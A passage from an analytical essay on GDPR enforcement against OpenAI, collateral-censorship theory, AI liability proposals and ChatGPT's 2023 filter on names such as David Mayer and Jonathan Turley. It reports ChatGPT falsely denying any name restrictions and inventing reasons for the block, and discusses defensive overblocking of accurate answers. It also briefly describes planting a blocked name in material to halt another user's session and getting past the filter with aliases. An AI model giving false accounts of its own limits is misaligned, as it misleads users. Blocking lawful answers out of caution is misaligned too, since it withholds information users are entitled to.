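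The Garante described the accuracy question as far from resolved. It treated the inaccuracy as a violation that was still continuing on February 15, 2024, when the Irish regulator became responsible for OpenAI, so it sent that part of the case to the Irish regulator. It kept the rest because it considered those violations complete by then.

On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) rejected that theory and annulled the whole decision. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main establishment in one EU country generally answers to that country's regulator, known as the lead regulator, for processing that affects people in several countries. The court held that a case must move to the new lead regulator if it has no final decision yet, whether the alleged violation is continuing or complete. The Garante should therefore have handed over the whole case in February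 2024. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, and split the legal costs because the questions were new.

The judgment left Europe with no surviving GDPR fine over generative AI, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Lawyers at ADVANT Nctm expect the Irish regulator to take up the remaining charges (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). The regulator already had the accuracy charge and both of noyb's complaints.

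Under the GDPR, a company risks a very large fine but seems unlikely to have to pay one. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) cites regulators' figures showing that only 1.3 percent of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. But the Garante's temporary ban took effect before any finding of wrongdoing, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy in response. The threat of losing a market for a few weeks may well have changed OpenAI's conduct more than the fine did.

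### Does a model contain personal data?

Whether filtering can count as erasure depends partly on whether the model contains any personal data to erase. OpenAI told the Garante that personal data should be considered "dematerialized" once the company has converted it into tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner took a similar position in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a language model stores statistical relationships between tokens rather than personal data. On this view, people can still exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

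The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter view that December. Its Opinion 28/2024 requires a case-by-case assessment of whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that data from it, or obtain it by asking questions, using any means reasonably likely to be used. A chatbot that readily recites true biographical details about people in its training data would have trouble meeting that standard.

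The board's test does not fit hallucinations very well, because it concerns training data that a model might reproduce. Holmen's name and hometown may have been in ChatGPT's training data, but the claim that he was a murderer probably originated in the model's answer. If so, the false personal data is in the answer, and the model contains only a tendency to produce it. That helps the companies' case for filtering, although a regulator could reply that the accuracy rule should make them remove a tendency to accuse a particular man of murder.

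The pending cases could settle some of this. According to *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet og statslige dataansvarliges databeskyttelsesretlige forpligtelser*, a legal memo for the Danish government's IT agency, Statens It, they are expected to provide guidance, including through the Irish regulator's decisions.

### When would a name block be enough?

noyb's position is that a company has to comply with the law whatever its technology can do. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer for the group, argued in noyb's 2024 statement that a system unable to produce accurate and transparent results cannot be used to generate data about individuals. The companies' best reply is that the GDPR asks for reasonable steps, and retraining an entire model over one birth date is not reasonable. A falsehood that no user can obtain also does no further damage. De Graaf's principle, taken literally, would lead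 to far more silence than a name block does, because no current assistant is accurate about everyone.

A name block could count as compliance only if the law accepted erasure in place of correction. The Garante's 2023 order accepted this only where correction was technically impossible, and the company has to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI's claim that it could not correct a birth date was more plausible in 2024 than it would be now, because an assistant that searches the web can often find the right date, and can say so if it finds nothing.

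Regulators would also have to accept that suppressing an answer is a form of erasure. They could do so fairly easily if Hamburg's commissioner is right that the personal data exists only in the output. If the model contains the data too, a filter looks more like what the GDPR calls restriction, in which an organization keeps the data but largely stops using it, often while a dispute is being resolved. noyb drew this distinction in Holmen's complaint by requesting a temporary limit on processing during the investigation, and deletion and fine-tuning afterward. A permanent name block would make the temporary limit the final remedy.

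The 2025 guidance from France's regulator, the CNIL, allows companies to use output filters where retraining would be disproportionate. But the CNIL prefers that they use general rules to limit the generation of personal data, rather than a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights, and a name block is a blacklist of this kind.

Even if a block is lawful in principle, someone has to decide who gets one. Schrems asked for an accurate date. If OpenAI could respond by removing him from ChatGPT, anyone with a public reputation would have reason to hesitate before reporting a mistake. Requiring the person's consent would solve that problem, but it would also let a politician with an embarrassing record choose to be blocked. The GDPR limits the right to erasure where freedom of expression and information requires it, and OpenAI told the Garante that it weighs erasure requests against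 competing rights. A regulator that accepted name blocks would need to make sure OpenAI weighed those rights when deciding whether to block a name.

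## Why a company may silence more than the law requires

An AI company that lets its assistant answer questions about a person risks a lawsuit, while the user gets most of the benefit of a good answer. Legal scholars described a similar imbalance in other businesses long before chatbots. They called the result collateral censorship, which occurs when an intermediary suppresses lawful speech because it fears liability for it.

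### Where the idea comes from

The law professor Michael Meyerson coined the term "collateral censorship" in 1995, and Jack Balkin took up the idea in a 1999 article. Balkin's *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018) gives a simple version, in which the state threatens company A to control what speaker B says. Losing a few speakers barely affects A's business, but repeated liability for what strangers say could ruin it. A therefore removes lawful speech too, as a precaution.

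Any threat of liability makes some people keep quiet, but Wu (2011) argues in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* that intermediaries suppress more than the original speakers would. Someone who accuses an employer of fraud on a message board may want to warn others, build a reputation or get revenge. The board's operator gains none of this and loses hardly any advertising income if one post disappears. The operator also knows less about the facts than the poster and has less time to check them. Wu expects true reports of corporate wrongdoing to disappear from financial message boards along with invented ones, because both can lead to a lawsuit.

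The person posting could in theory pay the board to take the risk, but bargaining over each post would be impractical, and someone willing to be sued may have no money to offer. A chatbot user who wants an answer about a legally risky name has no way to make such an offer.

Balkin's theory does not fit chatbots perfectly. He sees no special problem when the speaker and the party liable for the speech belong to the same firm, like a reporter and a newspaper, because the law assumes the newspaper has a stake in defending the story. A chatbot's answer comes from the company's own product, and the Munich court treated Google's AI summary as Google's own speech. On this view, a company that blocks a name is censoring itself, and defamation law already partly addresses this by requiring proof of fault.

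However, Wu's test depends on a company's incentives, and he criticizes courts for asking who "made up" the content. Nobody at an AI company wrote the answer or has a personal reason to defend it, and the company loses almost nothing by withholding it. Its incentives are closer to a message board's than to a newspaper's, so it may silence too much even if it has no good claim to an intermediary's immunity. This mainly harms readers. Eugene Volokh argues that readers' interests are one reason for the First Amendment to protect AI output, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, an installment of his draft article "Large Libel Models?"

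### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose users ask an assistant about a certain name 10,000 times a year. Each answer earns the company $0.01 and is worth $0.50 to the user. Two percent of the answers are false and do $20 of harm each to the person named. The company also faces a 1 percent chance each year of a claim that would cost it $200,000.

The company earns $100 a year from these answers and faces a legal exposure of $2,000, so it blocks the name. But the answers are worth $5,000 to users and do $4,000 of harm, so answering would have been better by $1,000. High legal fees could erase that small gain.

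If each false answer did $40 of harm, the total harm would be $8,000 and blocking would be right. But a company that faced no liability would consider only its own $100 and keep answering.

Setting damages equal to the harm would not solve the problem. A company that had to pay $4,000 for $4,000 of harm would still block the name, because it earns only $100 from answers worth $5,000. If users paid the full $0.50 per answer, the same company would answer when each false statement did $20 of harm, but not when it did $40. Few people would pay for each question about a person, though, so the company is likely to keep undervaluing the answers.

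The company could also fix only the false statement. Suppose a filter for this name costs $50 a year, reduces both the false answers and the chance of a claim by 90 percent, and leaves the useful information in place. The table compares the three choices. The last two columns show the value to users minus the harm and the cost of the filter.

| Choice | Company's yearly result | Net public value at $20 of harm | Net public value at $40 of harm |
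|---|---|---|---|
| Keep answering | −$1,900 | $1,000 | −$3,000 |
| Block the name | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Fix the false statement | −$150 | $4,550 | $4,150 |

The fix is easily the best choice for the public, and at $20 of harm it would be worth making even if it cost $3,600. The company still prefers to block the name, because the false answers that get past the filter leave it with $200 of legal exposure, twice what it earns. Even a free filter would have to catch more than 95 percent of false answers before the company preferred it to a block.

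That changes if the law treats a reasonable effort as enough. The company would then face no legal exposure, so it would choose the fix, because it would earn $100 and spend $50. A real company might also choose to answer because it worries that visible gaps would make its assistant look unreliable.

### Evidence from copyright takedowns

Copyright law provides the largest record of how companies handle complaints about other people's speech. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an American online service can avoid liability for its users' infringement by promptly removing material when a copyright holder sends a notice. The person who posted it can object with a counter-notice.

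Some researchers have tested companies by sending them invalid complaints. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) summarizes several of these experiments in a review by a former member of Google's removals staff. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a famous 19th-century political essay through ten internet providers, then complained that it infringed copyright. Seven of the ten removed it, even though it was long out of copyright. Oxford researchers did the same with a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A British provider took it down without question, while an American one first asked for the formal statements that US law requires, including one under penalty of perjury. These tests were very small, but they suggest that some companies remove material without looking at it.

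Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined real complaints on a much larger scale. They drew a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests sent over six months, most of them about Google's web search. The researchers and a team of law students reviewed the sample by hand. Nearly 30 percent of the requests were of questionable validity, and in one request in 25, the material was not the work that the sender claimed to own.

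All the requests in that sample appeared to be automated, but requests sent by people were no better. In a separate sample of requests about Google's image search, where senders mostly did not use automated systems, 70 percent raised serious questions. One person had sent 53 percent of the requests in this second sample. Neither sample contained a counter-notice.

Google was acting on 97.5 percent of takedown requests at the time, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*. If that rate applied to the web search sample, Google honored at least nine in ten of the questionable requests, even if every request it rejected was questionable. A questionable request may still be valid, so this is not a rate of wrongful removal. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the sample came from a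 single archive dominated by notices to Google and can't describe takedowns in general. Google helped fund the study, although the researchers say it had no influence over their methods or results.

Other data are less alarming. A 2018 study by Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren, described in the Stanford review, examined requests to remove 9,890 Israeli web addresses from Google's search results. At least 88 percent of the genuine copyright requests identified clear infringement, and only 5 percent targeted material that was probably lawful. But two thirds of all the requests concerned damage to someone's reputation rather than copyright, and most of those came from a single abusive sender. People who want to suppress unflattering information will evidently use any complaint procedure that works.

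Companies can also remove too little when the law puts less pressure on them. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexualized AI images on X, cites a 2024 audit of the platform by Qiwei and colleagues. X promptly removed images that the auditors reported as copyright violations, but left up those they reported as non-consensual nudity throughout the three-week test. Non-consensual nudity usually does far more harm than copyright infringement, so X appears to have responded more to the legal threat than to the harm.

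The comparison with chatbots is imperfect. Copyright law protects companies from liability in return for removing material, and companies that lose this protection risk high fixed damages. An American defamation plaintiff usually has to prove fault, and blocking a name does not cancel liability for what the assistant has already said. Those differences should make AI companies less eager to block names. But a name block removes everything the assistant could say about a person, whereas a takedown normally removes one page.

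A chatbot's answer also has no human author who might object to its removal. In an experiment by Fiala and Husovec, also in the Stanford review, creators paid a deposit to challenge a takedown before an outside arbitrator. If they won, they got it back and the platform paid. This system led to many more correct decisions, but it relies on someone caring enough about the removed material to pay the deposit. A user who asks about a blocked name will probably look elsewhere.

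### Evidence from medicine

Doctors sometimes order tests or avoid patients mainly to protect themselves from malpractice suits, a practice called defensive medicine. *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review of Its Status and Possible Solutions* distinguishes assurance behavior, such as extra tests and consultations, from avoidance behavior, such as declining to treat people who seem likely to sue. An AI assistant's stock disclaimers resemble assurance behavior, while blocking a person's name resembles avoidance behavior.

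Many doctors admit to practicing defensively. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a survey of emergency physicians in Türkiye, cites a meta-analysis estimating that about three quarters of physicians worldwide do so in some form. But that figure could include a doctor who orders one unnecessary scan a year, so it is a poor measure of how much care changes.

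Measuring the change requires a group of patients who cannot sue and a similar group who can, and NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* notes that few settings offer both. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found one in the US military. Active-duty service members cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but their dependents can, and so can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compares these groups and also uses closures of base hospitals, which changed where people got care. Inpatient spending was 5 percent lower when patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. The researchers call this evidence "suggestive". In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they said much of the difference seemed to come from fewer diagnostic tests.

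The same pattern may well hold among AI companies, where most would act defensively at times but only a small share of answers would be affected. That could still mean complete silence about a few people. The 5 percent figure may understate how much doctors' behavior changes, because a doctor who turns away a risky patient lowers spending, which offsets some of the cost of extra tests.

Medicine is a poor guide to which defensive behavior AI companies will choose. A patient can sue a doctor for doing too little, so a frightened doctor often does more. The person an AI company describes can sue over the answer, but the company faces almost no risk of a lawsuit for declining to say who someone is, so silence is safer for it than inaction usually is for a doctor. Doctors also owe duties to their patients, which should discourage avoidance, whereas an AI company may have no relationship with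 the person whose name it blocks.

Doctors also practice defensively because they fear bad publicity and dissatisfied patients, according to a European review cited in *Practice of defensive medicine among surgeons in Ethiopia*. The paper describes Europe as a place where doctors are not financially liable for malpractice. So abolishing AI companies' liability would probably not end name blocks, because a false accusation against a well-known person can embarrass a company even if nobody sues.

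### Who should be liable?

In Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, Mike Masnick suspects that blocking names is the cheapest way for a company to avoid nuisance threats, though the reasons for particular blocks are disputed. He argues that language models are tools, and that users who publish or otherwise act on a model's claim without checking it should be liable for the result. That rule would remove much of the legal incentive to block names.

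The best argument for holding only users liable is that the user decides whether to pass on a false statement and often knows enough to doubt it. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) praises the *Walters* decision partly because it encourages journalists to verify what chatbots tell them. AEI also expects the decision to encourage companies to warn users and reduce errors. But companies have that incentive because a careless one could still lose in court, and it would mostly disappear if only users were liable.

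In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh considers the related argument that an AI answer could be a useful starting point for research, much as a neighbor's suspicion can be a useful tip for the police, who are expected to investigate before they act. He replies that many users will stop at the first answer. He imagines a search that falsely reports a malpractice finding against a doctor named Jane Schmane. Prospective patients would choose another doctor, and enough of those decisions could ruin her practice. None of them would have repeated the accusation, so under Masnick's rule she would have nobody to sue. This seems to me a decisive objection to making users solely responsible.

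Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, would instead hold companies accountable for the harm their chatbots do. Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* proposes that a provider should be liable for a chatbot's advice whenever a human would be liable for giving the same advice, and should have the same free speech defenses.

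The case for this rule is that only the company can prevent a false statement before anyone reads it. Under the other rules, Schmane could lose patients for months before she found out why. Makers of other products generally have to pay for injuries their products cause, and Volokh points out that the law does not exempt the makers of driverless cars for the sake of innovation.

But a carmaker can charge buyers for much of what a car is worth to them, while a company that offers free answers cannot. In the worked example, full liability leads the company to block the name whether each false answer does $20 or $40 of harm. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Volokh predicts that companies worried about unpredictable juries would limit what their models say about real people, including accurate information. He adds that OpenAI can afford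 lawyers and insurance, but a new competitor might not. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh similarly fear that liability would shut down mental health conversations that help people.

Companies have an interest in exaggerating this danger. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, predicts in the Berkman Klein Center's *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government* that they will say full responsibility makes their models too expensive to run, as social media companies did.

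Volokh's own proposal for knowing falsehoods falls between these positions. Once someone tells a company that its model is making a specific false claim, the company would have to take reasonable steps to block that claim. He suggests a filter that checks each answer against a list of known falsehoods. The company would write the code once and add entries as complaints arrive. The filter would sometimes block harmless mentions of the person concerned and miss reworded accusations, but reasonable steps would be enough to avoid liability for knowing defamation. Volokh leaves open whether companies should also be liable for negligent design.

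The main argument for this rule is that a company can no longer plead ignorance once it has received a complaint. Volokh compares it to a bookstore, which can be liable if it keeps selling a book after learning that it contains a libel. Checking can also be easy. A quick search should show, for example, that a newspaper never printed a quotation the model attributed to it. If a credible source did make the accusation, Volokh would not require the company to investigate who is right.

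Wu objects that under notice rules a company may remove whatever someone complains about without checking, which would let anyone suppress a true statement by complaining. The takedown studies give that objection considerable support. The James Madison Institute's *AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* offers a narrower rule that would help. The company would be liable only if the claim could not reasonably be traced to any source, the user had not prompted the model to invent it, and the complaint identified the exact prompt and output. A politician could not use that rule against an accurate summary of a newspaper investigation.

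Even this narrower rule would let a company respond to a valid complaint by blocking the whole name. In the worked example, the fix leaves the company only $50 better off than a block, and paying a lawyer for an hour to read the complaint would cost more than that. To make the fix the cheaper choice, the law would have to make companies pay something for blocking accurate information, and neither proposal does.

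## The names ChatGPT could not say

In early 2023 OpenAI added a filter to ChatGPT that stopped it from writing certain people's names. Few users noticed until late November 2024, when some found that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer" and went looking for other names that caused the same error. The filter is probably the best-documented name block, and the history of each name gives some idea of how much fear of lawsuits contributed to the block.

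### Brian Hood's threat to sue

The first name on the list was probably Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire, northwest of Melbourne. Members of the public told him that ChatGPT was naming him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023). The scandal was real, but Hood was the whistleblower. He was then chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, the central bank subsidiary involved. The Supreme Court of Victoria had commended his courage, as Wilding points out in *Test case tanks*.

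In ChatGPT's version, Hood was guilty and had spent 30 months in jail. He told The Courier, in *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*, that the answers were five or six paragraphs long and that some paragraphs had the names, dates and places exactly right.

Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, his first step toward a defamation suit, and gave the company 28 days to act. By his account, OpenAI ignored the letter at first, then replied aggressively after several reminders and relied on a tiny disclaimer on its website. Hood also took the story to the press. OpenAI eventually corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message when someone asked about his past.

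Accounts differ on how the dispute ended. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), by the journalist Benj Edwards in Ars Technica, reports that it ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements before the deadline. The programmer Simon Willison, in a 2024 blog post of the same title, calls this an out-of-court settlement. Hood does not mention any agreement. He told The Courier that he gave up because a trial would have cost him tens of thousands of dollars, and he apparently did so only in February 2024. His account is first-hand and probably the better one, although Edwards may only have meant that OpenAI did part of what Hood had demanded.

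The error message helped OpenAI legally, even if nobody signed an agreement. Hood said that the changes had limited the harm to his reputation, and therefore the damages he could expect, so he could no longer justify the cost of a trial. Wilding notes that he would also have had to prove that enough people besides the original user had read the claim, and the error message reduced the number who would see it.

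OpenAI seems to have used the same remedy that spring for Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate whom ChatGPT had described as dead. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, by Binns and the law professor Lilian Edwards (2024), reports that Hanff asked the company in April 2023 to erase his data from the model, and that it responded with what he took to be a filter on his name. Hanff thought a filter was inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which it evidently did not do. His name was not among those that users found to be blocked in 2024, either because OpenAI had removed it from the filter or because nobody thought to try it.

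### How users found "David Mayer"

A few people had seen the errors much earlier. About a month after Hood's threat, a commenter on Techdirt pointed out that ChatGPT failed on Hood's name, and Benj Edwards ran into the same problem in mid-2023. Students of the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain noticed that ChatGPT could not say his name and told him at least a year before the story became news.

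On November 26, 2024, someone asked on Reddit why ChatGPT would not say "David Mayer", and the question spread across social media over the following weekend. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* then reported that "Jonathan Zittrain" and "Jonathan Turley" caused the same error. Users compiled a list that also included Hood, the CNBC anchor David Faber and Guido Scorza, the Italian data-protection official. By December 3 OpenAI had lifted the block on Mayer, but the other five names still caused the error.

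Nobody outside OpenAI knew which David Mayer it had meant to block, if any. Many users suspected David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. He told the Guardian that he had not asked OpenAI to remove his name, and The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) points out that ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild". The other candidate was a theater historian in Manchester who had died in 2023. OpenAI would not say whether the block was connected to him.

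### How the filter worked

OpenAI did not publicly describe the filter, so users had to infer how it worked from ChatGPT's failures. Zittrain described his own tests in an article for The Atlantic, reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space*. When he asked ChatGPT who had founded the center, it named two of his colleagues but not him. When he pressed it, it began another answer and stopped partway through. Sometimes it stopped just before his name, and sometimes a couple of syllables into it.

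The way ChatGPT stopped in the middle of a word suggested that a separate program was interrupting the model, since a model that had learned to avoid a name would be more likely to decline politely or write around it. The uneven timing suggested that this program ran alongside the answer instead of checking it beforehand. Zittrain mentions a theory that checking every answer before showing it would make ChatGPT too slow, given that nearly all answers are harmless. A parallel check avoids the delay but can fall slightly behind the text, so the user may see part of a name before the program stops the answer. In some cases ChatGPT also deleted everything it had written.

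The filter looked for an exact string of letters. ChatGPT could write about Zittrain if it included his middle initial, or if he told it to call him "banana", so the block came from the filter and not from the model itself.

404 Media reports that the error also appeared when users asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The prompt did not contain "david mayer" in its normal order, so a simple filter on prompts would have missed it. The program must have found the name in ChatGPT's answer. Typing the name anywhere in a prompt also caused the error, but this does not show whether the filter read prompts too, because ChatGPT often repeats words from the question.

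The best evidence that the problem was outside the models came from OpenAI's products for developers. Edwards found that the names caused no errors in the API, the interface through which other software uses OpenAI's models, or in the Playground, a site where developers test them. Willison also reported that the problem affected only the consumer ChatGPT apps. If the models themselves had lacked the names, the developer products should have failed too.

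Together, these signs suggest that a simple output filter checked each answer against a short list of names as the app displayed it. Zittrain asked OpenAI about the filter and reported that the company had added it as a patch in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT became unexpectedly popular, and had left it largely unchanged. OpenAI told him that a more refined version was on its to-do list.

### Did OpenAI block the names out of legal fear?

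Zittrain learned more from OpenAI than most reporters did. He had met some of its staff at academic workshops, and he disclosed that the company supports a data project at the Harvard Law School Library. OpenAI told him that the filter covered a tiny number of names, and that it might omit a name because of a privacy request or because ChatGPT kept hallucinating about the person.

OpenAI would discuss only Zittrain's case. Around 2023, it had spot-checked what ChatGPT said about a few professors, and the checker found the fabrications about Zittrain bad enough to add him to the list of blocked names. He had never complained about how ChatGPT treated his name.

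The table gives the known history of each name, and includes the radio host Mark Walters for comparison.

| Name | Known trigger | Legal action against OpenAI | Result in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | False claim that he went to jail for bribery | Threatened to sue in 2023, later gave up | Error, December 2024 |
| Jonathan Turley | False claim of sexual harassment, which he publicized in April 2023 | None | Error, as late as April 2025 |
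| Jonathan Zittrain | Fabrications that OpenAI found in a spot-check around 2023 | None | Error, December 2024 |
| Guido Scorza | Public requests that OpenAI stop using his personal data | Data-protection request | Error, December 2024 |
| David Faber | None known | None known | Error, December 2024 |
| David Mayer | A mistake, according to OpenAI | None known | Error until early December 2024 |
| Mark Walters | False claim of embezzlement | Sued in June 2023 | No error, December 2024 |

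Legal action alone does not explain which names were blocked, because ChatGPT could say "Mark Walters" when Edwards tried the name in December 2024, while Walters's lawsuit was still going. Privacy requests do not explain the whole list either, because Zittrain never made one. Some people suspected a connection with the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, which cites work by both Zittrain and Turley, but Ars Technica and 404 Media tried the names of other writers cited in the suit and got no errors.

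OpenAI has not said why it did not block Walters's name, but timing may explain it. The company made the filter in early 2023, and every trigger that anyone can date falls in that year. By the time Walters sued in June, OpenAI may have stopped adding names, or its lawyers may have preferred to argue in court that nobody believed ChatGPT's story about him.

Hood's case also suggests that OpenAI rarely reviewed the list. By February 2024 he had dropped his threat, and Wilding reported that the newer model no longer repeated the false claim. ChatGPT still couldn't say his name ten months later. OpenAI probably added Hood to the list for fear of a lawsuit, but he most likely stayed on it because nobody had much incentive to remove him.

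For the other names, the evidence that OpenAI feared legal action is weaker but still considerable. Scorza was exercising his rights under data-protection law, and he sat on the board of a regulator that had temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italians' data. Turley did not sue or threaten to, but he was an obvious potential plaintiff because he is a law professor and had publicly said that ChatGPT defamed him. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, suggested in The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) that legal risk might have been a consideration.

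Zittrain's case is harder to classify. OpenAI probably blocked his name because of Turley's complaint, before Zittrain had any dispute with the company, since it checked professors around the time that complaint made news. It may instead have wanted only to stop ChatGPT from spreading falsehoods about him, whether or not he was likely to sue. But ChatGPT was inventing facts about a great many people in 2023, and if accuracy had been the main concern, OpenAI would probably have done more than block a handful of names.

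Neither motive explains the unfiltered API very well, because a false accusation can harm someone and lead to a lawsuit whichever OpenAI product it comes from. The company seems to have quickly patched the product that most people used and done nothing more.

### How much did anyone know?

Mike Masnick of Techdirt objected to Benj Edwards's Ars Technica headline, which ended with "and we know why". He wrote that Edwards "falsely claims" to know the reason and revealed little more than the speculation already circulating. Edwards replied in the comments that his reporting was not false. He wrote that someone had added the names to a hard-coded filter, which dated from the settlement with Hood in April 2023 and existed to stop ChatGPT from making up information about people. He added that OpenAI read all his articles and had not disputed any of this.

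Edwards explained why the names caused an error, and he was largely right. Two weeks later, Zittrain's article confirmed that the filter dated from early 2023 and that OpenAI used it partly to prevent hallucinations. But Masnick was asking why these particular people were on the list, which Edwards had not established. His article says the names other than Hood's are "likely" there because of complaints about false answers, which was wrong about Zittrain. OpenAI's failure to dispute an article is also weak evidence, since it did not reply to his questions about the names.

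Masnick was also guessing when he wrote of OpenAI removing "the loud threatening complainers". That describes Hood fairly well, but Zittrain had not threatened anyone, as Masnick acknowledges, and nobody has found a threat from Faber. It matters whether OpenAI waited for complaints, because a company that checks professors on its own initiative will silence its assistant about more people.

### Namesakes and other bystanders

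A filter that looks for a string of letters affects everyone whose name contains it. Edwards guessed that hundreds or even thousands of people were called David Mayer. He pointed out that a teacher with a student of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list, and that people named David Mayer would have found ChatGPT much harder to use. The Independent's *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* reports that one user changed the name in their ChatGPT settings to David Mayer and asked for the account information, but this failed as well.

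The Manchester historian had already spent years being confused with a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list who had once used "David Mayer" as an alias. The professor's family told The New York Times that the confusion thwarted his travel plans, froze payments and blocked academic correspondence, and that the trouble lasted until he died at 94. His daughter Catherine said he would almost have enjoyed ChatGPT's problem with the name, because it would have vindicated his efforts. Whether or not OpenAI had him in mind, its filter, like the watch list, could not distinguish one David Mayer from another.

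Reuben Binns, the Oxford computer scientist who wrote with Lilian Edwards about Hanff's case, said in The Wall Street Journal that AI needs some way to distinguish people who share a name. The problem is worst for common names. Blocking "David Mayer" could affect people in most large cities, while blocking "Jonathan Zittrain" probably affects one well-known man and perhaps a few others.

The error could also interrupt work that had little to do with the person. According to Entrepreneur, a user who got it could not send another prompt in that conversation. The user could only regenerate the answer, which produced the error again. If a blocked name came up late in a long session, perhaps in a list of sources or a news summary, the user would have to start a new conversation.

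Benj Edwards expected similar trouble with web search. ChatGPT would probably be unable to answer questions about any page that contained one of the names, including his own article about them. A website owner could keep ChatGPT from processing a page by adding a blocked name to it.

Someone could also stop another person's session by planting a blocked name in material that ChatGPT was going to read. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, demonstrated this with an image. The user might not know why the session had ended. Ars Technica does not report that anyone used the trick maliciously, and stopping a chat is a minor harm. The harm would be more serious in a system that relied on ChatGPT to process documents from strangers, since any of them could contain a blocked name.

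### An error message that hid a decision

ChatGPT users saw the message "I'm unable to produce a response", and some also saw "There was an error generating a response". OpenAI did not disclose in either message that it had chosen to block the name. A reasonable user would have assumed that the software was broken, and the option to regenerate the answer would have strengthened that impression, even though trying again was pointless.

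When reporters asked why, OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might not provide certain information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" Mayer's name. It did not comment on the other names, and it did not reply to The Independent for the article *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. OpenAI's public explanation did not include hallucinations until Zittrain's article on December 17.

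These statements are compatible, because OpenAI could have blocked different people for different reasons. But the first was misleading about someone like Zittrain, because it suggested that OpenAI was respecting people's wishes when, in his case, it was covering up ChatGPT's tendency to invent things about him. The explanation for Mayer is also incomplete, because OpenAI has not said what kind of tool flagged the name or how that tool relates to the 2023 list, to which a human checker had apparently added Zittrain.

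ChatGPT's own answers about the block were worse. While it still could not say "David Mayer", it claimed to have no restrictions on specific names unless they met certain privacy or copyright criteria. After OpenAI lifted the block, a New York Times reporter asked what had gone wrong. ChatGPT replied, "I'm not sure what happened there!" and said it could normally mention any name that was not related to something harmful or private. It gave The Independent a different explanation, which included "data biases, and incomplete datasets".

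The model probably had no information about the filter, so it made up a reason. It was almost certainly not hiding anything, but users still received a false denial. OpenAI could have reduced the problem by adding a line to the system prompt explaining that ChatGPT blocks a small number of names.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to be vague. Telling users that Scorza or anyone else had asked for privacy would have drawn attention to that person. But OpenAI could have said, without giving a reason, that it had blocked a name. Users would then have known that trying again was useless and that another source might have the answer. Zittrain goes further and favors an independent public record of how companies shape their models' answers.

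The lack of an explanation also encouraged people to invent their own. 404 Media counted five threads about "David Mayer" on a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Many posters believed the name referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, whose family has long been a target of antisemitic conspiracy theories. An accurate error message would not have convinced everyone, but it would have left less room for speculation.

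### Turley's complaint

Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, has the strongest grievance of the people on the list. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of sexually harassing someone on a trip to Alaska with law students while he was teaching at Georgetown. There had been no such accusation or trip, and he had never taught at Georgetown. ChatGPT cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. When the Post looked into the story, it found that Microsoft's Bing, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, repeated the accusation.

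Turley did not sue. He assumed that OpenAI would correct the mistake, but it never contacted him. For more than a year, people who asked ChatGPT about him got an error message. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) describes his options as "Capone or Casper, gangster or a ghost", meaning that ChatGPT would either make false claims about him or not discuss him at all.

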